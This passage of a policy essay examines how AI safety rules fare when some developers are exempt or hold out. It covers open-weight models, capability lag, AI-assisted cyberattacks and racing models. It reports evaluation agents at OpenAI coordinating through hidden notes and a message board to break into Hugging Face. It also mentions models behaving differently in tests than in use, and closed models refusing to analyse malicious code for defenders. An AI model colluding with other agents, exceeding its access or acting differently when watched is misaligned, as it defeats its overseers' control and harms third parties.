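Exempting open-weight models is odd because nobody can withdraw published weights, so only a review before release could prevent the harm altogether. If a review of a closed model misses something, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Nolan notes that the exemption also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

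There are still practical reasons for it. The process is voluntary, and a Chinese company has little reason to give the American government an unreleased model. The administration also wants to support American open-source developers. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

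Some exempt developers are unhappy about being left out. They worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has, in effect, approved them, and some don't know whether they could submit an open-weight model. A voluntary review could therefore pressure developers outside it through their customers, but only if those customers care about the review, and many seem to care more about price.

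American companies already use models from developers outside the American rules. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb says that most of its AI activity runs on American models, and that it runs the few Chinese ones only through approved American service providers. This protects Airbnb's data, but it does not make Alibaba publish a safety framework. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but has not so far restricted the companies that make them.

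### Developers below the size thresholds

State laws also apply to companies that sign nothing, but they deliberately exclude some developers. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) each have legislation on frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers all three as background for their grades. California's law excludes developers through two thresholds, 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in yearly revenue.

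The revenue threshold can leave out people who know how to build a frontier model. In August 2026 Nolan reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three other senior researchers to found a start-up called Discovery Loop. If the start-up trained a model above the computing threshold while its revenue was still small, California would not require it to have a safety framework unless it counted as an affiliate of a larger company. Google would need a framework if the same people trained the same model there.

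The revenue test is also based on the previous year, so a company that earned $400 million last year and earns $4 billion this year has no framework duty until January, however capable its models become in the meantime.

The computing threshold can miss models that become capable without much computing power. A developer can make such a model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. A distilled model could stay below 10^26 operations and still do much of what the larger model does. American officials have accused China of taking American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and they have mentioned distillation as possible grounds for sanctions. If Chinese companies are distilling American models, some of the closest copies of frontier models may fall outside a law that defines the frontier by computing power.

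Where harm adds up user by user, exempting small developers allows little of it, because they have few users. But a developer's revenue is almost no guide to whether its system could cause a disaster.

### Do the signatories keep their promises?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' wording. They checked each company against each indicator, 480 pairs in all, by searching what the company had published up to 31 December 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if its publications showed that it had done what the indicator described,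 and zero otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple lowest with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Apple signed only in July 2024, and earlier signatories tended to do better, so its score is a little less damning.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across the three indicators for this promise. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other eleven companies scored zero. Weak protection is dangerous because whoever steals a model can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. But a low score doesn't always mean weak protection. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect, and others may have good security that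 they prefer not to describe in public.

Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they did. The scores therefore measure how well each company documented its conduct. A company's actual conduct may be better than its score, because unpublished work earned no credit, or worse, because Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts. It is also unclear how much the companies would have done without the promises.

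The first version of the promises, from July 2023, also left a gap. It applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would have promised nothing about its new models. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than a company's own best.

Nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 promises. The 2026 accord improves on this by requiring an external auditor, although the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

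The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are easier to inspect, but many of them are vague. Researchers scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Industries with decades of practice may be an unfair standard for a young one, but an AI company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company already follows each of these practices, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the low scores.

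A good framework does little unless the company acts on it, so the Future of Life Institute also looked at what companies had done. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and its reviewers graded each company in the areas they knew best. In risk assessment, which covers tests that companies have carried out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four an F. No company got higher than a D+ for preparing for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause.

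The three companies that failed overall were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (Europe). This counts against both the idea that poor practice is mainly a Chinese problem and the idea that the EU's stricter laws have so far produced safer developers.

The grades partly reflect how open the companies are. Five of the nine answered the Institute's questionnaire, and they received the five highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or answering may have raised their grades by giving the reviewers more to go on. The Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Small differences, such as Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87, mean even less because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators.

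There is even less evidence about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries (17%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Ten of the 30 had no safety framework documentation, and only one of the five Chinese agents had any.

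These figures don't prove that the safeguards are missing, because a developer may have safety practices it has never written up. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments.

Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a safeguard that those three developers build into their models reaches many products whose makers have published nothing about safety. The safeguard may not be enough by itself, because an agent can also send messages, run programs and buy things. A model that reliably refuses to explain a cyberattack could still do damage if a careless company connects it to the wrong tools.

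### Checking more than the documents

Some of the most important facts about a company never appear in its public documents, or appear too late. The Future of Life Institute could not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Nolan relays an account of a talk by OpenAI researchers, who traced a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face back to early May 2026. Agents that were evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving each other notes in an internal software repository, and they later used a kind of message board to share partial exploits and divide up the work. This was happening at OpenAI while the Institute was collecting evidence, but the Institute could not have graded it, because it stopped collecting on 3 June, before OpenAI had disclosed the break-in. Its reviewers gave OpenAI the best result of any company for risk assessment.

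Documents also can't show whether a system behaves the same way in ordinary use as in tests, a difference that Volkswagen exploited for years with its diesel cars. Someone outside the company has to examine the system itself to check this. A 2026 comparison of four flagship models by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found that safeguards differed widely between developers.

Even when the facts are public, people can disagree about whether a company has kept its word. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that doing so required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or undermining human oversight, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI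 replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The framework is too vague to settle the dispute. In the version that METR quotes, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. The Midas Project can reasonably argue that deception is an associated risk, because a model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it deceives its operators, while OpenAI can reasonably argue that the risk is small if the model cannot act alone for long. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but when the wording is this vague,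 the company gets to interpret it first.

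## What happens when one capable AI model is available without the rule?

Whoever is right about OpenAI's framework, OpenAI can still tighten GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards or withdraw it, because the model runs on OpenAI's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options for every copy that people download. One open-weight model can therefore limit what a rule achieves even if every other developer follows it. How serious this is depends largely on how much time separates the model from the best closed ones, and on whether defenders can use that time.

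### Which safeguards survive a download

Suppose a company offers a model that is good at finding security flaws and forbids using it to attack other people's systems. When the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can enforce this rule by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, watching for suspicious patterns, and closing accounts. If someone gets around the filter, the company can fix it, and the fix then applies to every customer.

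Refusals are the only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model, and people can often remove them. The developer cannot monitor requests or close accounts when people run the model themselves. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options on release. Safeguards did little to slow AISI's own tests of two Chinese open-weight models.

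A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can still add its own filter, and many customers would rather pay for hosting than buy the hardware. A rule can therefore cover much of the ordinary use of an open-weight model, though it is least likely to cover use by people who have a reason to avoid it.

The developer cannot recall the copies, so anyone who prefers the first version can keep using it, and a safer second version doesn't help much. A law that takes effect a year later can bind new releases, but it likewise can't withdraw the models that are already out.

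Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model is one precaution that still works after the model is downloaded. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, while Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. This followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that keeping offensive cyber material out of a model's training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk.

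### How far do open models trail closed ones?

The lag is how far the best model without the rule trails the best model with it, measured in time. Researchers usually measure the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one instead. That gap can overstate the lag, because a closed model whose developer ignores the rule may be better than any open one.

The research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months. AISI's July 2026 analysis, which covers only cyber abilities, gives four to seven months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities. The longest figure, up to nine months, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions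 are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November 2026.

| Estimate | Date | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | General | Up to 9 months (projection) |

The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese developers to fall further behind because of tighter controls on chips and because American companies are getting better at stopping others from training on their models' output. That may happen, but the article doesn't show how the nine-month figure follows from those obstacles.

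The other estimates differ partly because they come from different kinds of tests. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, each on one skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites. On these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also had models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that one, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months.

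AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Still, a real intrusion is a long series of steps, so the seven-month figure is probably more useful to a defender.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate, the gap would be closer to eight months than four. But the post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly. AISI similarly thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made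 no special effort to get their best performance.

All of these measurements are backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to count the months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index, was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had already reached that level. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are how long open models took to reach 51 after a closed model did, while what matters to defenders is how long open models will take to reach 60.

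The lag could well be longer. Epoch put it at four months in May, when the gap on its index was eight points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. To close it in four months, open developers would have to improve about twice as fast as OpenAI did. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber abilities when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, arrived in April 2026. It says its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps.

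American tests had similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at building exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

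For cyberattacks, four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for past models, but it is less certain for Mythos Preview and its successors.

### Is the lag long enough for defenders?

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models may find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

Suppose a new closed model finds a weakness in software that hospitals use, and an open-weight model able to exploit it appears four months later. Hospitals that repair the weakness in three months finish a month before the open-weight model appears, but those that need nine months are exposed to attackers using that model for five months. If the open-weight model appeared after seven months instead, the slower hospitals would still be exposed for two months.

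This assumes that the defenders start on the first day, which requires access to the closed model or a warning from someone who has it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. A large software supplier might be on that list, but a small hospital is unlikely to be. The exposure is:

months of exposure = delay before starting + repair time − lag

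If the result is negative, there is no exposure. A hospital that needs three months but starts two months late is exposed for one month.

Average repair times can be misleading here. Suppose 70 of 100 hospitals finish in three months and the other 30 take nine. A four-month lag protects the 70, which would otherwise have been open to attack, but it leaves the other 30 exposed for five months, and attackers can look for them. The average repair time is under five months, which makes the lag look nearly long enough.

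The slower hospitals also fall behind if new models keep revealing new weaknesses. Suppose a new batch of repairs arrives every four months and a hospital needs nine months to complete each one. After three years, nine batches have arrived and the hospital has finished four. A constant lag of a few months would not give it enough time to catch up, so it would have to make repairs faster or replace the software.

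Publishing a security fix can also help attackers find the weakness it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. In such cases the lag between open and closed models gives no protection, because the open model already has the ability it needs. The risk depends on how many days pass between publishing a fix and installing it, and software makers can shorten that delay.

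### What attackers actually used in 2026

The best-known case so far involves DeepSeek. In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it calls Vapor Panda and links to China had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the hackers mostly used a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

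They used the models through ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. A human operator set the goals and stepped in at decision points. The techniques were familiar but carried out at a new pace. According to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, whose remarks were reported in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

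It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. It separately told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets had been compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. The figure of nine is better supported, though the true number may be much higher.

The campaign shows that capable attackers will use a model that doesn't stop them. Showing displacement would also require evidence that the group would otherwise have used a model with better safeguards, or had tried one and been refused. None of the published accounts of the campaign includes such evidence.

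The FBI came closer to explaining the choice in a notice of 13 November. It had examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes the FBI's three reasons, of which only the last relates to a safety rule: the models' balance of capabilities, their low cost, and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing" (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its flaws).

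Price alone might have decided which model Vapor Panda used, whatever the safeguards. In one of its intrusions, the agents that did the planning read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. AISI estimated that a test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $1,200 on the Claude model and $17 on the DeepSeek one. The comparison is rough, since prices depend on how many tokens the model reads and how many it writes, but a difference this large could easily decide the choice for a group with 200 targets.

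It is also uncertain whether the attacks depended on open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own machines, and may also have paid for subscriptions to other advanced models. If the group ran DeepSeek's model itself, the company could not have noticed or stopped the attacks. If it used DeepSeek's online service, the company could have closed the account, and the failure would be due to the developer's inadequate safeguards, which can happen with closed models too.

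Attackers use closed models as well. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* covers an earlier case, described by security researchers at Unit 42 in July 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used models from both Chinese and Western companies. So some attackers keep using a developer's models after it adopts safeguards, and others may never have used those models. How much a partial rule prevents depends on the share of stopped attempts that succeed elsewhere, which is still unknown.

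ARTEX shows that withdrawing published code achieves little. Its creator published the code in July 2026 and took it down in October because so many attackers were using it. By then, other people had copied it, and modified versions, including a commercial edition, continue to spread.

### The case for publishing weights

Most people who use open-weight models have ordinary reasons. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A small business can adapt one cheaply, and no supplier can alter or retire its copy. Demand for these models is large. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

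Open weights also let outsiders inspect the numbers inside a model. Some safety research requires this, and AISI says that includes some of its own work. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people working on defence, but that academics studying how attackers might use AI find it much harder to get. A company could give more of these academics access without publishing the weights, but it would still choose who inspects its model.

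A model without the rule can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but safety restrictions meant to hinder attackers made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Developers of closed models could fix part of this problem by approving defenders in advance, but a company may not have time to apply during an attack, and a downloaded model needs no approval.

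Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos seems right about slow organisations, which gain little from a tool that finds flaws faster than they can repair them. Delangue's point holds for companies like his own, whose staff can start using a new model the same day.

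These benefits mostly don't depend on the model being good at cyberattacks. An open-weight model with weak offensive skills would work just as well for handling patient records, cheap adaptation and much safety research. A rule could therefore restrict the release of a few dangerous abilities and leave most open models alone. Such a rule would weaken defence somewhat, because defenders need much the same skills to find flaws as attackers do.

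### Marginal risk

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether even a narrow restriction would work. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. His argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could do with existing tools.

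If an American company has an open-weight model that is worse at hacking than Kimi K3, withholding it would barely hinder attackers, because they can download Kimi K3. The company's customers would lose a useful model for almost no gain in safety.

A cheap model that nobody can monitor adds risk even when its abilities are not new, so comparing abilities alone can understate the marginal risk. On AISI's narrow tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model that had been on sale for five months. But on tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. Anthropic can also close the account of someone who misuses Opus 4.5, whereas nobody can monitor a private copy of V4-Pro.

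A bigger problem appears when many developers use the argument one after another. Suppose existing tools lead to 100 serious attacks a year and each new open-weight model raises the number by 2%. The first developer can truthfully say that its model adds only two attacks a year. The next developer compares its model with a baseline of 102, which includes the attacks added by the first, and again finds a small increase. After ten releases there are about 122 attacks a year, although no developer added more than three.

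The argument can fail even with two developers. If both are about to publish equally capable models, each can say that its own release makes no difference because the other model will be available anyway. Each is right, given what the other does, but the harm would not happen if both held back.

One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every release in a year with the tools that existed on 1 January. The tenth developer could then no longer treat the first nine releases as normal. But blocking the tenth model does nothing about the nine that people already have, and its developer could fairly complain of being penalized for its rivals' decisions. A fixed baseline makes more sense for a rule that covers all ten from the start. A company deciding about one model can reasonably ask what that model adds to today's tools, but a government writing a rule has to consider the combined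 effect of all the releases it permits.

The recent restraint of some Chinese developers could matter more collectively than for any single model. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already in circulation, so one more model with similar hacking skills might add little to what attackers can do. But if the developers of the strongest open-weight models all keep the next jump in those skills out of their releases, attackers may have to rely on current models for longer, giving the slower hospitals more time to make their repairs.

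## Do developers outside a rule push those inside it to give it up?

The alignment tax is the money, time or abilities a developer gives up by building a safe system instead of an unsafe one that is otherwise the same. When Tencent and Moonshot AI weakened the hacking abilities of their latest models, they gave up something a rival could still sell. If two companies have equally good models ready in March and one spends three more months on safety tests, its tax is three months of sales plus any customers it loses for good.

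A safety rule that everyone follows burdens every developer, so nobody falls far behind. If a holdout avoids that burden, adopters have a reason to drop the rule. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the choice developers face as one between performance, which makes a developer more likely to win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The pressure to drop a rule depends on how large the burden is. Developers can easily keep a safeguard that adds almost no burden, or that customers want anyway, whatever the holdouts do.

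### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this pressure. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

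Suppose an adopter with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. A holdout with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1 scores 0.5 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The adopter can win only by choosing a safety level below 0.4. If it chooses one just below 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to just over 60%, so in this example the adopter makes everyone safer by being somewhat less cautious. This is the best argument for abandoning a rule that a rival ignores, and it doesn't depend on the adopter being greedy or insincere.

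If the holdout took no precautions, it would score 0.6, and to win, the adopter would have to keep its own precautions below 0.3, which equals its lead in capability.

The holdout may not go that far, since a disaster would hurt it too. Armstrong and colleagues include a number for enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the result is:

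leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1 and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. In the second case, the holdout would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake, which would give it slightly less than a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an average value of 0.3, so overtaking isn't worth the risk. Halving the enmity lets the leader be as careful as doubling its lead would.

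The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. When everyone's capability is public, the top two teams are likely to be closer together in a larger field, so the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind. Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams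 take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. But once teams know their own capability, hiding it from the others isn't always safer, as the 42% and 56% in the last column show.

### Do more competitors make developers more reckless?

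Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that a race with more companies is more dangerous. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

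When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained why in an account of the work published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers teach. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Competition can still allow for more safety under some conditions. When there are few companies, giving each of them more resources may lower the risk, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A public project that puts safety first can make private competitors more cautious. And if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too, because they no longer have to go as fast to stay ahead of it. A developer that keeps its safety rule may therefore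 reduce the pressure on everyone else, if the others believe it will keep the rule.

An earlier model by one of the three gives a different result for the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve its chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A player that is stricter than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All players end up at the same level, and which levels can last depends on the most reckless player's preferences.

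More players can help because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Each player's loss in a catastrophe shrinks much less as players are added. But by the same formula, a third competitor helps only if the most reckless player values winning less than it fears catastrophe.

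Encouraging more developers on this basis would be a mistake. Polborn assumes that an extra developer adds danger of its own only if it is the most reckless one, and that assumption is false when developers' risks are independent. In the model, extreme recklessness by everyone is also a stable outcome, however many developers there are.

Competition can even slow some companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long in the hope of learning from a rival's experience. An adopter may be glad to let a holdout go first if it can survive the holdout's accidents and learn from them.

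### When would rivals slow down together?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would not slow down even if the danger were great. If a catastrophe would do every player the same harm whoever caused it, the risk is the same whichever option a player chooses, so it cancels out of the decision. For example, a developer that expects a 20% chance of disaster whether it or its rival gets there first still prefers to be first, and it would prefer this just as much if the chance were 60%.

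The argument fails if a developer can change the risk by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The more advanced company can lower this risk by waiting.

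Whether a company waits depends on how large the risk is. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development. The rate of disaster from racing, suitably averaged, has two important cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. If the rate is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is above 1, a slower pace is stable and racing at full speed all the time is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last.

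In one example in the middle range, the leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again. If the rival races throughout, this earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slows down. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it keeps both companies racing even though both would earn more if they paced together.

The companies can escape this if each keeps to the safe pace unless the other breaks away, in which case it races too. A promise that depends on a rival's behaviour can therefore still be useful, since the threat of a race may hold the rival back. But the threat works only on a company that would dislike the race, so it won't deter a holdout that sees little danger in one.

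It also works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. A company that keeps a model hidden before release can build a lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about internal capabilities, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model more information usually adds danger. The conclusions differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once and have no agreement to protect. AI companies release models repeatedly and can react to each other, so I think the case for openness is stronger for them.

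Expectations matter in both models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that drops a rule because its rivals might race could help cause that race.

### Escape clauses in company policies

Anthropic's original framework committed it not to train more powerful models until its safeguards were adequate, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment in February. It explains that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced systems. Jared Kaplan,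 the company's chief science officer, told Time that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. The expectation that others would be careless was enough to change the rule.

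The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For AI that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. A company could carry out all of these useful measures and still be unable to make that argument.

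Some promises still don't depend on what competitors do. GovAI points to Anthropic's commitment to keep at least its existing level of protection against chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic promises to follow some of the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps this arrangement.

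A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and says Anthropic could have written the condition into the original if it had always intended one. That criticism seems fair, because customers, employees and governments had read the first policy as a promise about Anthropic's own conduct.

The reasoning behind the change is still hard to dismiss, because a careful team that loses to a reckless one may protect nobody. But every developer can use the same reasoning. If each waits until it is confident that the others are being careful, and most publish too little to inspire that confidence, none has to start being careful itself.

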